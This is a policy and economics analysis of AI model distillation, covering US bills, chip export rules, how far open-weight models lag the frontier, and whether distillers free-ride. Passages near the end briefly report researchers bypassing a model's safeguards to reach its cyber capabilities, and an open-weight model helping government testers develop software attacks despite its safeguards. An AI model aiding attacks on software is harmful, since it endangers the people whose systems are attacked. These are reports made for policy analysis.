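Congress acted slightly before the White House. On 15 April, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is meant to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS.

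The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies from countries of concern that extract American models, and the networks of fraudulent accounts that help them. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, officials would also have to publish a list of attackers and update their findings every year for three years. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add those companies, and some affiliates, to the Entity List. Suppliers generally need a licence to send American technology to a company on this list, which the Commerce Department normally refuses to grant. The president could also choose to freeze the companies' property under emergency economic powers.

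Just Security defends that discretion because the president could offer to hold back sanctions if a company stopped. It also values the required findings on how much each developer depends on distillation, something the public record does not show. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill's aim but calls for narrower wording so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

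On 23 April Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies the White House memo on distillation. It committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing good defensive practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposed no penalty. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compares these steps to the ineffective American response to two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft, and regrets that the memo did not mention chip controls. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and sent Beijing a formal protest.

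Competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging information, and according to Just Security, uncertainty about what the law allows had limited what they shared about distillation. It recommends that regulators issue a statement like the one they published on cybersecurity in 2014, followed by statutory protection for such sharing.

In July, US and Chinese officials discussed the dispute directly in Chengdu. US Commerce Department officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and Chinese regulators defended distillation but said they were open to acting against such theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*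 (2026). On 23 July he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to IP theft.

Both governments thus made action depend on intellectual-property theft, the weakest part of the legal case. If Sokhansanj is right that ordinary outputs are neither copyrighted nor secret, training on them may rarely count as theft, and China's offer to act would cover few cases. The American threat has a similar weakness, although a president can impose sanctions without first proving theft in court.

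China is right that distillation is a standard technique, and Kratsios called its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. But a Chinese commitment to act against anyone who uses false identities or evades bans would help the providers more than any agreement about theft.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), from a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that the United States had not put any developer on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, and Anthropic says Zhipu was still collecting Claude's outputs in the summer of 2026. This suggests that listing a company does little by itself to stop distillation. A listing mainly restricts a company's access to chips, software and technology, while blocking sanctions would also disrupt payments and hosting, according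 to Just Security.

On 22 October, two House members introduced a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the US standards agency and industry write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation. It contains no sanctions on distillers.

### The chip rule and the APEC summit

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new limits on advanced chips in overseas data centres, effective 19 November. Chinese developers had been going abroad to rent computing power they could not import. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked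 data centres.

A chip's performance in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the limit corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979\times 8}\approx 758\ \text{chips}$$

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, rounds this to 750. DeepSeek's H800s have the same calculating speed. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 750 of them could fine-tune a model of V3's size on all 57.6 billion tokens from the largest campaign reported in June, taking about 14 hours per pass through the data. Repeating V3's whole training run would take them about five months, and a larger model would take much longer. The rule therefore hardly limits distillation, but it could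 seriously slow the pretraining of new base models.

Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the department will consider requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation would affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on remote computing, because the defences interfere with post-training while the limits would mainly affect pretraining. The Business Times, citing an unnamed source, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing.

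Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, but chips appeared neither in Trump's opening remarks nor in China's account of the meeting. Neither government is known to have announced any agreement on distillation. Two days before the meeting, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the chip rule and would respond if Washington went ahead, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

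### What is in force and whom it reaches

By early December 2026, the United States had restricted Chinese developers' computing power but had not publicly imposed a sanction for distillation.

| Measure | Status | Consequence for a distiller |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, 23 April | In effect | None directly; companies get information and help with defences |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee | Possible Entity List designation and frozen property |
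| Bessent's warning, 23 July | Threat | Possible sanctions and Entity List designation |
| AI Cyber Defense Act, 22 October | Introduced | None directly; voluntary standards |
| Chip rule | In force since 19 November | Less computing power for companies based in China, whether or not they distil |
| Entity List additions, 23 November | In force | None; the listings concerned chip diversion |

If Congress does not pass the Model Theft Act before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four chip bills that lawmakers were trying to attach to the annual defence bill, and the Model Theft Act is not one of them.

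Almost all of these measures are aimed at China. If a Brazilian company with no Chinese owner opened accounts under false names and trained a model on Claude's answers, Anthropic could sue in the United States. It could then ask Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to recognise the judgment, which the court can do without a treaty. But Anthropic would have trouble proving its losses, as it would anywhere else. The Model Theft Act would probably not cover the company, because the Act's sanctions are for entities from countries of concern.

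Existing American powers are broader. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on the Entity List, wherever it is based, if it considers the company a threat to national security or foreign policy. On 23 November it listed Megaspeed, a data-centre company from Singapore, and six other companies in Southeast Asia because it suspected them of diverting AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which allows sanctions on foreigners from any country. The act applies only to significant theft of trade secrets, so it would be useful mainly against someone who had extracted hidden reasoning.

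The chip rule also gives Washington some influence over the Brazilian company. Most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence, unless an exception applies, such as the one for qualifying American companies. The department could refuse licences for a company it suspected of distillation, though the stated reason for the rule is that chips sent to these countries may end up serving China. The department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules. The United States has announced no comparable policy for countries that tolerate unauthorised distillation.

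## Whether a haven can rely on pretraining done elsewhere

A country that tolerates unauthorised distillation protects its developers from penalties at home. To make competitive models, those developers still need a base model, access to a teacher model, chips and skilled staff. The country can import each of these to some extent.

| What a haven needs | How it can import it | What could end the supply |
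|---|---|---|
| A base model | Download open weights | Developers stop publishing new ones, though existing copies remain |
| A teacher | Buy access to an API, directly or through resellers, or download an open-weight model | Providers close accounts, hide reasoning or withhold their best models |
| Chips for post-training | Buy or rent them | Export controls |
| Chips for serving users | Buy or rent them, in numbers that grow with use | Export controls, or a cloud company's refusal |
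| Skilled staff | Recruit abroad | Better pay elsewhere |

Staff may be the hardest to import. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, and a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000. A small country would have to outbid at least DeepSeek for people who have worked on large training runs.

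### Pretraining at home or downloading weights

Several Chinese companies pretrain their own base models, though with much less computation than American companies use. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about eleven times as high, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150. So a large haven can come close to a six-month-old frontier model with perhaps a tenth of the computation, but it still has to do a substantial pretraining run.

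Some Chinese developers may rely on each other for pretraining. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a piece in the newsletter aiproem, relays a claim made in conversation that DeepSeek supplies a nearly frontier-level base model by publishing its weights, and that everyone else closes the remaining gap through post-training. This is hearsay and probably exaggerated, since Epoch AI also lists separate training runs of similar size for Alibaba and Zhipu. But any company could work this way, because the weights are public.

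The United Arab Emirates has tried both routes. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, pretrained a family of models called Falcon. It trained the largest, Falcon-180B, on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 2-70B took less than a quarter as many. Yet when Falcon-180B came out in September 2023, it scored 112 on Epoch AI's index, while Llama 2-70B scored 114. The margins of error overlap, but the Emirates had clearly gained little in general ability over a model that anyone could already download for free. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek's V3 scored 133 with slightly less computation than Falcon-180B. Some of that difference comes from methods that nobody had in 2023, and some presumably from DeepSeek's staff.

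In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which was cheaper than pretraining its own. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen on a public collection of reasoning traces from another open-weight model, then used reinforcement learning. Singapore's national programme pretrained its first SEA-LION models itself, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but later built larger versions on weights from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The programme aims for good performance in Southeast Asian languages, which does not require a frontier model.

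Neither country is known to have distilled a closed model on a large scale against its provider's terms. All the evidence of such campaigns comes from China, so any conclusion about small havens is an inference and could be wrong in either direction. China has a huge domestic market, many experienced researchers and its own chip industry, which all help it use a teacher's outputs. A small country has less of each, and the US government could hurt it more by refusing chip licences. But American providers sell openly in many small countries, so a developer there wouldn't need a false identity to open an account.

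A small country also has less reason to tolerate unauthorised distillation because it can download and adapt the best open-weight model, with most of the post-training already done. Distilling a closed model would at most close the remaining gap to the frontier, so the benefit depends on the size of that gap.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day up to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to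 score higher outright to count as level.

One can make a rougher estimate from two scores. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stood at 163 on the index and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158, according to SCSP. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so

$$\text{lag}=\frac{163-158}{14}\approx 0.36\text{ years}\approx 4.3\text{ months}$$

Comparing release dates gives almost the same lag. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, was the first model to score higher than K3, which came out 4.4 months later. But Epoch AI gives each score a margin of about three points either way, so the lag could be anywhere from one month to eight if the two errors are independent.

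The result does not confirm Epoch AI's four-month average, though it looks similar, because the two are calculated differently. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months. Epoch AI's figure is lower because it counts near misses as matches. Measured in points, K3 therefore narrowed the gap considerably.

A developer also stays ahead with a given model for longer than the lag in ability. Fable 5 had been on sale for five weeks when K3 appeared. If Chinese models also improve by 14 points a year, one would reach Fable 5's score in late November, five to six months after Anthropic released Fable 5.

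*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cyber skills of two Chinese open-weight models with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

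Most newer measurements are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's own October 2026 cyber estimate for GLM-5.3 and a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

| What is compared | Lag | When |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, many tests (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | January–May 2026 |
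| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months for GLM-5.2 | June 2026 release |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 | June 2026 release |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

These figures cover open-weight models from any country. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The open-weight figures are more relevant to a small country that downloads weights, while the Chinese figure is a better guide to what a large haven can build.

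Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that they understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot practise on. It adds that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly and make the gap look larger than it is. Epoch AI leaves out models that companies have not released, so the gap to the best existing model may be larger than it reports.

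The lag also varies a lot by subject. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that human voters ranked K3 first at programming web pages, but that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi puts the model at least four and probably six months behind overall, and thinks it is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. If he is right, one would expect this pattern from a developer that trained on the outputs of strong models but had too few chips, though good post-training researchers could also produce it.

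### Other explanations for a short lag

Rivals can catch up quickly without training on anyone's outputs. Researchers change jobs and talk, companies publish methods, and once others learn that something works, they know where to spend their effort. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information to work from.

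Like the changing gap between Chinese and American models, the history of the open-weight lag is inconclusive about distillation. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, mostly before the reported campaigns. The lag was four months in early 2026, when some of the campaigns were running. But the cyber lag that AISI measured shrank over roughly the same time. The comparison with 2023 is also complicated because Meta's Llama models were then among the best open-weight models.

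A student's particular weaknesses could be better evidence of what it learned from. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested K3's cyber skills on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32% and never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models scored 76% and reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards. The article suggests that K3 may be weak here because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a distiller could not have collected the answers.

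That would explain the result, but there are other possible explanations. K3 is also weak at the hardest mathematics, which no provider blocks. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability ever in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, a developer four months behind in every subject would not yet have matched those models' cyber ability. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing many followers on pairs of equally difficult subjects where providers block only one of the two.

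### What happens when the teacher is withdrawn

A student that only imitates has to wait for its teacher. Its lag behind the best model in existence is roughly the sum of three delays:

$$\text{lag}=w+d+s$$

Here $w$ is how long the provider keeps a new model to itself, $d$ is how long the distiller takes to collect outputs and train on them, and $s$ is the student's remaining shortfall, converted into months of frontier progress. Suppose $w$ and $d$ are two months each and the student is 2 points below its teacher, which is 1.7 months at the current pace. The lag is then 5.7 months. If the provider starts keeping its best models private for eight months, the lag grows to 11.7 months. Public comparisons would not show the change, because they cover only models that outsiders can test.

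Better defences affect the other two terms. Closing accounts lengthens $d$. Hiding reasoning traces may increase $s$, though OpenAI's experiment suggests that the effect depends on how much computation the student uses.

Governments can also cut off access to a teacher model. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Fable and Mythos after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and gained access to its cyber capabilities. The government also initially told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. These were security measures, but they would also delay anyone trying to distill the models.

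Suppose a haven is 5 points behind the frontier and loses all access to teacher models. If it made no progress of its own, the gap after a year would be 19 points, or about 16 months. If its developers could improve by 7 points a year unaided, half the frontier's pace, the gap would be 12 points, or about ten months. So the damage from losing access depends mostly on how good the haven's own research is, which can't be judged from a short lag.

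Even with full access, distillation may not make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. According to a guess in its newsletter, distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. The evidence for that saving is thin. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used other methods, so distillation can account for only part of the difference. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but human preference is a generous test for a small model, and the newsletter notes that OpenAI's mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

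MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs. If they could copy a finished American training recipe, they would not need so many experiments.

### How a haven could continue without the provider

A developer can use a teacher model to get started and then let the student learn from its own attempts, the way R1-Zero learned mathematics. The teacher's ability then no longer limits the student on tasks that software can check, and the haven depends much more on chips and a supply of good tasks than on access to any company's API.

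Inkling is an example with the roles reversed, an American model whose fine-tuning began with outputs from China's Kimi K2.5. It scored 148.7 on Epoch AI's index, effectively level with K2.5's 148.2. This shows that a company with its own base model can match a teacher model after using its outputs only at the start of fine-tuning.

Open-weight teachers further weaken the dependence argument. A developer who has downloaded Kimi K3 can query it for years without an account and can read its token probabilities. Neither Moonshot nor the US government can take the copy back. However, the copy will fall further behind newer models. If the frontier keeps advancing by 14 points a year, a model that is 5 points behind it today will be 12 points behind in six months.

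A haven that relies on open weights needs someone to keep publishing new ones, and companies change their minds about doing so. Meta argued for open weights in 2024 and later moved towards closed models, though it has said it will eventually offer open versions. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed models, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. A small country that starts from Chinese weights depends on Chinese developers instead of American providers. If those developers themselves rely heavily on American teacher models, closing the American APIs would eventually slow the small country too.

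Frontier developers may also pull ahead because they can use their best models in their own research before anyone else has access to them. Distillation can't counter this advantage. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the advantage was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

### What a shorter lead costs the frontier developer

A developer has to recover the cost of a frontier model mainly before competitors match it, because competition then pushes the price down. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the length of this lead can matter.

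Suppose a company spends $4 billion to develop a model and sells 100 trillion tokens a month for 18 months. Serving costs $5 per million tokens. During its lead the company charges $10 per million and earns $500 million a month. Once a rival matches the model, the price falls to $6 and the company earns $100 million a month. With a lead of $L$ months, its profit in millions of dollars is

$$\text{profit}=500L+100(18-L)-4{,}000$$

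| Lead | Earned during the lead | Earned afterwards | Profit | Return on $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $6.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.6 billion | 65% |
| 8 months | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 25% |
| 6 months | $3.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion | 5% |
| 4 months | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | −$0.6 billion | −15% |

Every month of lead is worth $400 million, and the company breaks even at five and a half months. Shortening the lead from twelve months to four turns a good investment into a loss.

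Distillation is not responsible for all of that $3.2 billion. If rivals would have caught up in six months anyway, by hiring people and reading papers, distillation shortened the company's lead by two months, which cost it $800 million. In this example, those two months determine whether the model makes a profit. If rivals would have caught up in four months anyway, distillation cost the company nothing. Nobody has measured how long rivals would have needed without distillation, so the real loss can't be calculated.

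The result also depends on how far the price falls. If customers like the company's other services or find switching inconvenient, the company might still charge $8 after a rival catches up and earn $300 million a month. A four-month lead would then return 55% and a twelve-month lead 95%, so the company would build the model either way.

So far, short leads have not stopped American companies from investing. Anthropic's annual revenue rate passed $65 billion in 2026, while open-weight models were only months behind. This may be a poor guide to the future. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. If customers start to switch, the real market could resemble the version of the model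 in which the price drops to $6.

A developer that expects a short lead could keep building models but spend less on each, or release new ones more often so that one of its models is always ahead. It could also protect its lead by selling its best model only to customers it trusts, or by keeping it for internal use, but then no one else would have access to it.

### Lower prices and wider access

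In the same example, customers gain what the company loses. When the price falls from $10 to $6, buyers of 100 trillion tokens save $400 million a month, and eight extra months at the lower price save them $3.2 billion. The total benefit is larger because some people who would not have bought at $10 will buy at $6. If they buy another 50 trillion tokens a month, worth $8 per million to them on average, they gain a further $100 million a month.

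Quick imitation of an existing model benefits users more than it hurts the developer, but it could discourage developers from building new models. If the company foresees a 15% loss and cancels its next model, users lose that model entirely, including the months when they would have paid $10 for it. Patents involve the same trade-off. We can't say which effect is larger without knowing how strongly investment responds to a shorter lead, but the growth in AI spending through 2026 suggests that the response has been weak so far.

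Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison by human voters while costing 40% less. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro $0.28. Distillation accounts for at most part of these price differences, since a company may also have a more efficient design or accept a thinner margin to win customers. The venture investor Tunguz argues plausibly that open models keep prices and margins competitive and make the whole market move faster.

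Open weights also provide benefits that a cheap API does not. AISI points out that users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. A hospital in a small country could use the model while keeping its patients' records on its own machines, and a university could study the model's internal workings. These benefits reach many people who could not buy Claude or would never do so.

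The same openness also creates a risk that prices do not reflect. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping the two governments' testers develop attacks on software, and once the weights are public, nobody can add a safeguard to every copy. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without restrictions. If distillation shortens the lag, it makes useful models cheaper sooner but gives defenders less time. Whether that is a good trade depends on the model. Earlier access to one that is good at translation and homework is almost all benefit, but a few extra months to prepare for one that can break into company networks could matter a great deal.

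### Whether paying customers are free-riders

An API customer helps pay for the provider's investment. In the example, half of every $10 covers serving and the other half goes towards the $4 billion. A business in a haven that pays the list price to have Claude write its software is therefore not free-riding.

A distiller pays the same price but uses the answers in a way that can reduce the provider's future income. At the example's prices, a campaign of 57.6 billion tokens, the size assumed earlier for Alibaba's alleged requests up to June 2026, would contribute $288,000 towards the cost of the model. If it shortened the provider's lead by two months, it would cost the provider $800 million, and the provider would have to charge about $14,000 per million tokens to make up for that. The distiller would have paid for the answers but not for the damage to the provider's lead. That damage is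 closer to what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the bargain or that the price leaves out. If rivals would have caught up just as fast without the campaign, the distiller has broken the provider's terms but has not damaged its lead.

Some distillers pay the provider less than list price. A developer that shares a bulk subscription among many users may pay less than its requests cost to serve, and one that buys logs of other people's conversations pays the provider nothing directly. These cases fit the definition of free-riding much better.

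Free-riding on another company's pretraining can be authorised. When Singapore's programme downloads Llama or Qwen, it contributes nothing to the pretraining that Meta or Alibaba paid for, but both companies chose to publish the weights. American developers, including Nvidia and Thinking Machines, also free-ride with permission when they train on outputs from Chinese open-weight models. Epoch AI adds that the companies with the most computation can copy the methods of companies with less, particularly when those companies publish their work.

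Chinese developers may be saving on research and training data at American expense, but they themselves paid to pretrain the base models behind Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. A small country that downloads all its models relies far more on pretraining done elsewhere, and it can do so without breaking anyone's terms.
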